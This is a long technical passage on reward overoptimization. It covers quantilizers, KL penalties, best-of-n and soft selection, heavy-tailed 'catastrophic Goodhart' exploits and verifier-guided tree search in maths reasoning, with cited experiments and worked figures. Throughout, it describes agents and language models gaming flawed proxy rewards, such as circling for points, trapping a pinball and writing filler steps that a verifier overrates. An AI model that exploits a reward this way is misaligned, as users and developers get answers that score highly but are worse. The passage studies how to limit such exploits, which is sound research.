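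The argument assumes that, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of states whose reported reward exceeds any level δ is at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 states and one corrupt, a threshold of 0.968 leaves at least 32 states, from which the agent picks at random. It picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time and otherwise earns at least 0.968, so its average reward is at least about 0.94, or within about 0.06 of the maximum.

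Choosing at random among high-scoring *policies* doesn't give this protection. If there are many ways to reach a single corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may lead to it, so a random choice would probably pick one that does. Everitt and colleagues avoid this with a version that ensures different policies collect reward in different states, but they describe it as unsuitable for practical use. Language models have the same problem, because if a model can phrase an exploit in thousands of ways, every phrasing adds to the exploit's base rate.

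Everitt and colleagues then tested the simple agent on a small grid. It had one corrupt tile, with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. All other tiles were worth 0.1. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each, beside the reward an agent would earn by picking with equal probability among the tiles above the threshold and staying there.

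| Goal tiles | Q-learning (a standard maximizing method) | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | Fair pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers did far better than Q-learning, which sat on the corrupt tile almost all the time. With two or four goal tiles, they did about as well as the theory predicts. With one goal tile, they fell well short of the prediction at the higher thresholds, although all three thresholds let through the same two tiles and should have given the same reward. The agent evidently didn't choose as evenly as the idealized one.

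A grid with one bad tile is a very clear-cut example of a rare exploit. Everitt and colleagues also discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle endlessly for points instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than a winning run, so they speculate that a quantilizer could give up that 20% and choose among many winning strategies. This reasoning is less encouraging when cheating scores far more than playing properly, because the quantilizer then has to give up much more of its score.

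Carey's experiments were closer to real use because they relied on human demonstrations. He gave each of three games a flawed proxy reward. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish quickly. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a simulated one-legged robot for leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving ahead. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, which players can inflate by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

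For each game, he ranked the recorded human attempts by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. He compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the proxy.

In all three games, the maximizing agents gamed the proxy and the quantilizers beat them. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, at q = 0.01. Larger values of q gave no substantial improvement there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

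The results didn't follow the theory. The guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because the bumper trick there can only lower the true reward, but quantilizing did not do best in that game. This may be partly because the quantilizers were approximations. Carey notes that they were based on only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour and imitated the chosen part imperfectly. The guarantee also only limits how much harm selection can add, and doesn't ensure that the attempts with the highest proxy reward are better than the rest. In two of the three games, the proxy was apparently too poor a guide for selecting on it to help.

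## How do search caps compare with KL limits and soft selection?

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually restrain it with a penalty on KL divergence instead of a cap on candidates. Training then maximizes:

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base policy, r is the proxy reward, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. This objective has an exact solution, the *tilted distribution*:

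π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^{r(y)/β} / Z

Z is the average of e^{r/β} under the base policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same for every policy and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

Tilting depends only on differences in score. With β = 0.5, if one answer scores a point higher than another, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e², or about 7.4. A very large β leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and a very small one puts nearly all the probability on the highest scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, tilting shifts the whole distribution up by 1/β, and the KL divergence from the base policy is 1/(2β²) nats. The average score therefore rises by √(2 · KL), the same square root that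 limits the gain in Aouad and colleagues' theory.

Language models can't sample from this tilted distribution directly because, as Khalaf and colleagues point out, choosing even the next token would mean adding up scores over every possible continuation of the text. Developers instead train a model to approximate the distribution, or draw several answers and select among them.

### Best-of-n is almost a tilted distribution

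Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u of the proxy's ranking (from 0 to 1) by n · uⁿ⁻¹. Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN paper derives the policy with the highest win rate against the base policy at a given KL divergence. The win rate is the average rank of the returned answer, so the solution is a tilted distribution with the rank in place of the score. It weights each answer by e^{cu}, where c sets the strength of the tilt.

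Best-of-n's weight uⁿ⁻¹ equals e^{(n−1) log u}, and log u is very close to u − 1 near the top of the ranking, where almost all the winners are. Best-of-n therefore closely resembles a tilted distribution with c ≈ n. The match is worst at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the best possible policy with the same KL divergence wins 67.6%. At n = 100, the two win rates agree to five decimal places.

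Beirami and colleagues add that published comparisons tend to understate best-of-n's performance because they use a formula that gives only an upper bound on its KL divergence. They also compared best-of-n with sampling until an answer beats a fixed score, which is the exact form of a quantilizer. Best-of-n had the better win rate at a given KL divergence, while the threshold method raised the reward more for the same computation.

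This optimality depends on measuring success by the proxy's ranking, and it does not necessarily extend to true reward. With normally distributed scores, best-of-64 raises the average score by 2.34 standard deviations, while a policy tilted on the scores themselves raises it by 2.52 at the same KL divergence of 3.17 nats. The gap becomes much larger if a few outputs have extremely high scores, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores and tilting uses their size.

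Best-of-n also needs no estimate of its own KL divergence. A developer who trains with a KL penalty has to estimate the divergence from a limited sample of text, and Gui and colleagues warn that training may exploit errors in the estimate. In their experiments, trained models differed a lot in answer length, but the estimated KL divergence didn't reflect this.

### Softer ways to select

*Soft best-of-n* draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{λr}. Here λ corresponds to 1/β. The table shows the probabilities for four candidates.

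| Proxy reward | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 25% | 16% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 34% | 72% | 100% |

When λ is zero, the method returns a draw from the base policy. As λ grows, it approaches best-of-n, and as n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the tilted distribution. It always returns one of its n draws, so no output can be more than n times as likely as it is under the base policy, whatever λ is.

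In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) studied how far soft best-of-n falls short of the best policy when the proxy is wrong. They conclude from their theory and experiments that softening reduces overoptimization, especially with a poor proxy. Their theory compares upper bounds on the shortfall, so it shows when soft selection has the better guarantee, which doesn't always mean it performs better. They also count any error in the proxy as overoptimization, a looser definition than a fall in true reward.

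Soft selection isn't obviously better than drawing fewer candidates. In the earlier example, true reward equals rank, except that the top 0.1% of answers are worthless exploits. Best-of-1,000 has an average true reward of 0.37. Soft selection among the same thousand candidates, with λ = 30 applied to ranks, averages about 0.94, but so does best-of-30, with 3% of the computation. Soft selection and best-of-30 return almost the same distribution of ranks, so they have almost the same true reward whatever the exploits look like.

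Softening is more useful when it uses raw scores. If all the candidates for a prompt score about the same, soft best-of-n picks nearly at random, while best-of-n still picks the top scorer, even though the differences may be noise. However, soft best-of-n adds a second setting to tune, λ, and its best value depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

Khalaf and colleagues' *Best-of-Poisson* has one parameter, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. This multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by (μu + 1) · e^{μ(u−1)}. The factor is at most μ + 1, which is also the average number of candidates, so capping that average limits harm in the same way as a fixed n.

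When both methods reach the same average rank, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds that of the tilted distribution, which is the optimum, by at most 0.007 nats. This is a small improvement, since best-of-2 exceeds the optimum by only 0.02 nats in the same comparison. Being able to set μ to any value is more useful, because it lets a developer choose a strength between best-of-2 and best-of-3. Khalaf and colleagues describe the method as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback that needs no training. That holds if the training reward is the answer's rank, but ordinary training uses the raw score.

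### The same KL divergence can mean different amounts of optimization

It would be convenient if a KL limit could be translated into a cap on n and back. Gao and colleagues found that it can't. They trained policies by reinforcement learning against the same proxy reward models they had used for best-of-n, and the gold score followed a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and β is unrelated to the penalty per nat of KL. The formula can't be right near zero, because its slope goes to infinity there, but it fitted well elsewhere.

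Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to fall from it. Best-of-n's divergence grows slowly as n increases, but reinforcement learning changes the policy a little at each step, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this divergence may have nothing to do with reward. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways that add to the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a tiny, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

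Best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked more alike when Gao and colleagues measured optimization by proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher than that of best-of-n. So a developer who switches from best-of-n to reinforcement learning can't assume that the KL divergence that worked before will still give the highest gold score.

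Surprisingly, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given KL divergence as policies trained without one. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores, and it made the gold score settle earlier. Gao and colleagues compare this to stopping training early. If they are right, the penalty acts as a cap on training, and the developer still has to find the right place to stop. They caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings. The training algorithm also had a built-in limit on how fast the policy changed, which seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

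### A small KL divergence can hide a large exploit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL limit can fail completely when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average score above the target.

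The proof builds such a policy, which returns answers that score above a very high threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the base policy. These answers add at least c to the average score, because each scores more than t. The policy's KL divergence from the base policy is at most (c/t) · log(1/p) nats, where p is the probability of such answers under the base policy. When the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises.

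Suppose a base-policy answer scores above t with probability 1/t³, so the average score is 1.5. The table shows three policies built with c = 10.

| Score threshold (t) | Chance of exceeding it under the base policy | Chance under the new policy | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
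| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed scores, a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average by only about 0.02 standard deviations. In the heavy-tailed case, the same divergence raises the average score tenfold. Best-of-n would need about 1,800 draws to match that increase, because it can only choose among the samples it draws.

If the huge scores come from errors in the proxy and true quality has a light tail, the new policy's answers are on average no better than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A developer would see a very high reward and almost no divergence, as they should when training succeeds. The result covers language models because a reply is built by adding tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution of replies, there is a token-by-token policy that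 produces it.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty would more likely let both reward and divergence increase, possibly with real gains in quality. They are more worried about a fixed KL target, which many developers use. They argue informally that a policy can raise its score within a fixed divergence by making its exploits rarer but more extreme, or by giving up some quality elsewhere to make room for them. Once scores are large, giving up quality works better, so they expect average quality to end up near that of the base policy.

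Capping n doesn't fully protect against heavy tails, which can wipe out the gains from best-of-n as n grows. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for picking at random above a score threshold, as a quantilizer does. In both cases, this happens only in the limit of very strong selection. A KL limit can fail at any strength, because it doesn't stop a policy from concentrating on a few extreme outputs.

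#### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

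Sampling seldom reaches the extreme tail, so the study also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but it was extremely improbable. A policy that returned it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. For this reward model, a KL limit would have blocked that exploit. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed total score suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

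Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. Kwa and colleagues prove that selection keeps improving true quality when quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Independence is the weak assumption, as their counterexample shows. In it, quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy is perfect except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it has large random errors that average zero. Very high scores then almost always come from answers in that range, because excellent answers are much rarer than large errors. Under heavy selection, average quality goes to 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because answers at the top of the range need the smallest errors to score well. Either way, quality stops improving while the score keeps rising.

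They also favor this kind of dependence as the explanation for why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though open reward models seem light-tailed, but they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

One remedy is to cap the reward, so that no output can score high enough to be worth pursuing regardless of its drawbacks. Replacing scores with ranks has the same effect. But either change can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are truly heavy-tailed. If its reward stops counting gains and losses beyond some size, the agent has no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a loss at the limit.

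### Limits that count rare outputs

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs the system returns, so an output that becomes a trillion times likelier adds little if the system seldom returns it. A cap on n limits the density ratio of every output separately, as a quantilizer does. The *chi-squared divergence*, a compromise between the two, averages the density ratio itself and subtracts one. The table compares best-of-64 with a policy that returns some output 10% of the time even though its base probability is one in a quadrillion.

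| Measure | Best-of-64 | Policy that exploits the rare output |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.17 | 3.13 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 31 | 10 trillion |
| Largest density ratio | 64 | 100 trillion |

Both policies would pass a KL limit of 3.2 nats, but the second would fail a limit on either of the other measures. A cap on n also keeps the other two measures low, whereas a low KL divergence does not limit the largest density ratio.

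A chi-squared limit gives a guarantee that a developer can check with ordinary samples. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ under the base policy. The proxy, measured in standard deviations, is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. No policy can raise the average of the leftover part by more than the square root of its chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives:

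gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

For best-of-n, the chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). With a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.45 standard deviations with five or six candidates and falls to zero by 22. Real gains would usually be larger. For example, with independent, normally distributed noise, best-of-6 would gain about 1.0 standard deviations, and more draws would keep helping. The guarantee is conservative because it covers the worst error possible at that correlation, but it can be computed without samples from the extreme top of the ranking.

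Laidlaw and colleagues proposed chi-squared limits for reinforcement learning agents, which act over many steps. They apply the limit to the situations an agent ends up in rather than to its choice of action in each one. Kwa and colleagues cite Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective. The trading program is a simple example, since a modest change in each decision made a market crash far more likely. For selection among a model's answers, Aminian and colleagues describe a chi-squared method by Huang and colleagues, who also prove that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is large and the reward model's error is fixed.

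No measure of distance helps much if the base policy is a poor reference point. Cohen and colleagues argue that staying near a base policy trained to imitate people can still fail. An imitator has to guess what people would do in situations its training data doesn't cover, and if it is cautious, it gives some probability to many actions, including ones that no person would take. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a million, a KL limit of 14 nats, which is less than reinforcement learning may use, lets a trained policy take that action every time. If the action leads somewhere unfamiliar, the imitator predicts poorly what people would do next, so further bad behaviour may add little to the divergence.

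A cap on n suffers less from this problem because a single best-of-64 selection can make the action at most 64 times more likely, which raises its probability to at most about one in 16,000.

### More computation with a fixed target

With a cap on candidates, how hard a system optimizes depends on how much it computes. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) separates the two with a method called QAlign. QAlign targets a tilted distribution with a fixed β, so more computation brings its answers closer to that distribution instead of continuing to push the score higher.

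QAlign starts with one answer from the base policy. At each step, it picks a random position in the current answer, keeps the text before it, and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new answer with probability:

min(1, e^{(r_new − r_old)/β} · L_old / L_new)

L is the length of an answer in tokens, and the length ratio corrects for the way the method picks positions. With β = 0.5, a new answer of the same length that scores 0.5 lower replaces the old one 37% of the time, and one that scores higher always does. The method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard sampling technique. The constant Z cancels because the rule compares only two answers, and the developer doesn't need access to the model's probabilities.

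After many steps, QAlign chooses a final answer from those it has collected. For problems with a definite solution it takes a majority vote, and for open-ended tasks it returns the answer most similar to the others on average. It doesn't choose by highest score, which removes another opportunity to select for the reward model's mistakes.

Faria and Smith show, under strong assumptions about the distribution of scores, that best-of-n also approximates a tilted distribution, but with a β that shrinks as n grows. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of one, their formula gives a β of about 0.45 for 64 draws and 0.29 for 4,096. Extra computation therefore changes the distribution that best-of-n approximates, while in QAlign it only reduces the approximation error.

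Experiments support this. On school maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base policy and a reward model trained for the task, QAlign's errors kept falling as computation increased, while best-of-n eventually got worse. With more general reward models, trained on a public set of preferences, best-of-n began overoptimizing with less computation. QAlign did better than best-of-n and majority voting across five sets of questions on maths, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions. It also beat a version of the model that its developers had trained directly on the preferences, even when that version used majority voting with the same computation.

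If β is so small that the fixed, tilted target consists mostly of exploits, more computation will produce those exploits more reliably. A developer has to choose β with the same limited knowledge of true reward she would have when choosing n. QAlign also lacks best-of-n's limit on harm, because each new answer reuses part of an earlier one. The density ratio of an output under the target is e^{r/β}/Z, so it stays low only if the scores are limited. If the scores are truly heavy-tailed, Z is infinite and the target doesn't exist.

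## Does step-by-step tree search overoptimize faster?

The limit on how much harm best-of-n can do depends on every candidate being a fresh sample from the base policy. Tree search doesn't meet this condition. It scores unfinished answers, drops the weak ones and has the model continue from the rest, so later candidates all begin with text that has already been selected. Most research on tree search uses maths problems, because their solutions divide into steps and an answer key supplies the true reward.

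### Searching one step at a time

Suppose a language model has to solve this problem: "A theatre ticket costs $12 and children pay half price. How much do two adults and three children pay?" The answer is $42. *Step-level beam search* has the model write several opening steps, scores each with a trained verifier, keeps the best few, and has the model write several continuations of each. It repeats this until the solutions are finished. Beam search in machine translation works the same way, except that it adds a word at a time instead of a step and scores candidates by the model's own probability instead of a verifier.

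The verifier is usually a *process reward model* (PRM), which estimates whether each step is correct, or an *outcome value model* (OVM), which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current step. The scores below are invented.

| Opening step | PRM score | OVM score |
|---|---|---|
| There are 2 + 3 = 5 people. | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| A child's ticket costs 12 ÷ 2 = $6. | 0.95 | 0.90 |
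| Two adults pay 2 × 12 = $24. | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Three children pay 3 × 12 = $36. | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With a beam of two, search guided by the PRM keeps the headcount and the child's ticket calculation. The headcount is correct, but the model is likely to follow it by multiplying five by $12, so the OVM scores it low and search guided by the OVM keeps the two ticket calculations. Some developers train their PRMs to predict the final outcome, so the distinction between PRMs and OVMs is not always clear in practice.

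*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) can return to branches it has rarely explored. In each round, the program moves down the tree of steps, choosing branches by their average score plus a bonus for those it has tried less often. It then adds a new step, has the model finish the solution, scores the result, and updates the average of every step along the path. If the child's-ticket step has averaged 0.8 over three rounds and the new solution scores 0.9, the step's average becomes 0.825. The natural way to cap this search is to limit the number of rounds.

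### How selection compounds

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, and at each step the search draws four candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one. Each choice is a small best-of-4, which costs log 4 − 3/4 = 0.636 nats of KL divergence. The density ratio of the whole solution is the product of the ratios at each step, so the logarithms add up:

KL(whole solution) = Σₜ KL(step t) = 20 × 0.636 ≈ 12.7 nats

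Best-of-n on complete solutions would need about 900,000 samples to move that far from the base policy. The step-by-step search generates 80 steps, as much text as four complete solutions.

| Measure | Best-of-4 on complete solutions | Best-of-4 at each of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Text written, in complete solutions | 4 | 4 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.64 | 12.7 |
| Largest possible density ratio | 4 | 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion |
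| Rise in total score, if it is the sum of 20 independent, normally distributed step scores (standard deviations) | 1.0 | 4.6 |

These figures assume that every solution has exactly 20 steps, that the four candidates are independent draws from the base model, and that no two are the same. On easy problems the model often writes the same step twice, so 12.7 nats is an upper bound. The trillionfold ratio applies only to a solution in which every step outranks all the alternatives the model might have written. Equal divergence also doesn't mean equal damage, because much of the divergence from tree search, as from reinforcement learning, may come from choices that don't matter.

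Still, a cap of four candidates per step limits harm much less when the search applies it 20 times. To keep the harm limit of best-of-64, a developer could let the search choose among four candidates at no more than three steps, since 4³ = 64.

Step-by-step search most amplifies exploits that build up gradually, like the trading program's run of sell orders. Suppose the model writes an empty filler step one time in five, and the PRM scores filler highest because it contains no mistakes. Without selection, the model writes five filler steps in a row about once in 3,000 tries. Best-of-4 on complete solutions can raise that to at most one in 800, while best-of-4 at each step raises it to about one in 14. If an exploit needs only one odd step, best-of-4 at that step makes it at most four times as likely as under the base model.

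Errors also compound across steps. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses a search that keeps one partial solution at a time. A partial solution is viable if some continuation still reaches the right answer. At each step the search can fail because the model writes no viable candidate, or because a dead end outscores every viable one by luck. Drawing more candidates makes the first failure rarer but the second more likely. The chance of avoiding failure throughout the search is at most the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, so a search with at least a 5% risk of failure at each of 20 steps fails at least 64% of the time. If the search keeps w partial solutions, the second failure requires w dead ends to outscore every viable candidate, which is rarer but still possible.

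But the base model also has to stay on a viable path at every step. If it does so 80% of the time at each of 20 steps, it solves the problem about 1% of the time without help, while a search that does so 95% of the time at each step solves it 36% of the time. The verifier's good judgements therefore compound as well as its bad ones, and the theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger for a real verifier.

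Joo and Klabjan's proof also assumes that verifier noise is normally distributed and independent between candidates, but real verifiers often make the same error on different candidates. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), cites a study that trained a model against a PRM and found that 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the answers were rephrased. If a PRM gives higher scores to a certain phrasing, dozens of dead ends can share that phrasing and fill a wider beam.

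### Search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has the clearest measurements of how verifier-guided search scales. Yu, Li and Wang tested two 7-billion-parameter language models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K's school problems and on MATH, competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Their beam search drew eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, with either an OVM or a PRM as the verifier. They compared it with repeated sampling, which generates independent solutions.

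*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led repeated sampling by more than 20 percentage points with one finished solution per problem, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. For the last two rows, the training data excluded the level tested.

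| Problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

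The shortfall generally grows as problems get harder. It is clearly larger on unfamiliar problems for the OVM, but only slightly larger for the PRM, whose training labels Yu and colleagues describe as noisy.

In most of these negative results, coverage still rose under search, but more slowly than under repeated sampling, so they don't show that search made answers worse. Coverage also favours repeated sampling, because 32 independent attempts are more varied than 32 solutions that may share their opening steps. If the base model solves a problem once in 20 tries, 32 attempts will include a right answer 81% of the time, but someone still has to pick it out. A proof checker can do that easily by testing every solution, but it is hard when a user wants one answer and there is no answer key. On the other hand, comparing equal numbers of solutions favours search, which generates about eight times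 as much text for each solution it finishes.

Yu and colleagues' evidence of actual overoptimization comes from a different test, in which they kept eight partial solutions throughout and increased the number of candidates competing for those places. Coverage did not improve and in some cases fell.

Yu and colleagues also examined the problems that OVM-guided search failed when it kept 8 of 64 candidates. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the model had written at least one workable partial solution, but the search dropped them all. These figures somewhat overstate the OVM's mistakes, because a partial solution counted as workable if any of 4 continuations (16 on MATH) reached the right answer. Some of these partial solutions may have been so unlikely to succeed that an accurate verifier would also have ranked them low.

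Relying less on the verifier helped the search keep workable partial solutions. Soft selection among the candidates raised the rate at which it kept one by up to 12 points. Having the model finish each partial solution once and scoring the finished version raised the rate by up to 6 points. Yu and colleagues tested both changes only on the selection steps, so the effect on final answers is unknown.

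### Where accuracy itself fell

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had already found a fall in accuracy, rather than coverage, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems and trained a PRM to predict whether the model would reach the correct answer. Their earlier PRM, trained on another model's solutions, was so easy to exploit that even best-of-n sampling exploited it.

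Snell and colleagues compared best-of-n, beam search and *lookahead search*, which judges a step by generating up to three more steps and using the PRM's score at that point. Beam search did much better than best-of-n at small budgets, but by 256 solutions its lead had mostly gone and it often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst for the same computation, partly because they counted the extra steps toward its total.

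Their breakdown of problems by difficulty is more informative. On the easiest two fifths of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two fifths, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest fifth no method helped much. Heavy search favoured some solutions that ended in repetitive steps, much like the filler example, and some that were only one or two steps long.

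Yu and colleagues found that search fell furthest behind on hard problems, while Snell and colleagues found that it did harm on easy ones. The two results are compatible. On an easy problem, most of the base model's answers are already right, so heavy selection can't improve much and can favour whatever the PRM overrates. On a hard problem, right answers are rare, so search can improve the chosen answer a lot and still discard many right solutions that 32 independent attempts would have included.

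A single cap therefore suits neither group. Snell and colleagues chose the search method and settings for each difficulty level and nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation, but they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled solutions per problem and did not count the computation this took.

### Later tests, including some where more search helped

Newer verifiers haven't clearly made tree search worthwhile. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with its matching process reward model (PRM) on 23 sets of problems.

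| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep 1 of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep 1 of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | 652 |

Beam search and MCTS were not significantly different from best-of-8, and MCTS generated eleven times as much text. Best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, finished a solution only about half the time. The PRM's scores also correlated less with a correct final answer earlier in a solution, at 0.37 ten steps before the end compared with about 0.5 near the end.

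The two rows that keep a single candidate come closest to testing compounding. Over solutions of about nine steps, going from 6 candidates to 20 raises the upper bound on KL divergence from roughly 8.5 nats to 18, yet accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, well within the noise. The actual divergence was probably much lower than this bound because the model often repeats itself. Even so, there is no sign of the collapse that a trillionfold density ratio might suggest.

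In some experiments, more search kept helping. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, varied the beam width from one to four on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and the number of continuations they drew from each partial solution equaled the width. With a PRM, all three models did best at a width of four, gaining 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points over a single sample. With the model's own probability as the score, one model stayed flat and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. These losses are not much larger than the standard errors, but they are in the same direction as the translation results.

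Dalal and colleagues also offer a formula for the largest useful number of candidates:

n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

Here Δ is the average gap in score between a right candidate and the wrong ones, and σ is the noise in the scores. The formula gives about 8 candidates when the gap is twice the noise, and about 91 when it is three times the noise. At that number, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the single right one. Dalal and colleagues say that searching beyond it should make results worse, but this doesn't follow from their model. When the gap equals the noise, the formula gives only two candidates. But if one candidate in a hundred is right, picking the highest score still finds it about 8% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. Search does worse than no search only if the verifier systematically scores wrong steps higher than right ones, as can happen when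 the score is a model's own probability.

Joo and Klabjan also found gains from wider search in their experiments, despite their theorem. They tested two small language models on four sets of maths problems, and raising the budget from 16 parallel solutions to 64 improved PRM-guided beam search in all eight combinations. On MATH with a Qwen model, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 76.6%, which only brought it about level with best-of-64 at 76.8%. With the other model, Phi-3.5-mini, beam search beat best-of-64 on all four sets. Their own variant, which keeps high-scoring partial solutions that also differ from each other, beat ordinary beam search in most cases, scoring 70.2% against 66.4% on MATH with Phi.

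Part of the reason may be that their search kept one candidate in four at each step at both budgets, so a larger budget preserved more alternatives without making each selection stricter. Yu and colleagues' coverage stalled or fell when they made more candidates compete for the same eight places. A developer setting a cap should therefore look at the ratio of candidates drawn to candidates kept, as well as the total. But a fixed ratio doesn't guarantee protection. Beam search lost accuracy on Snell and colleagues' easy problems even though it also kept one in four at every budget, perhaps because the descendants of one early high-scoring candidate can crowd out all the others.

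The quality of the verifier matters at least as much. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that changing the PRM significantly changed both the search and its results, and argued that developers should choose the search budget to suit their verifier. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained with a new method had its largest lead over an OVM, 4.9 points, when the search drew 12 continuations of each partial solution, the most tested.

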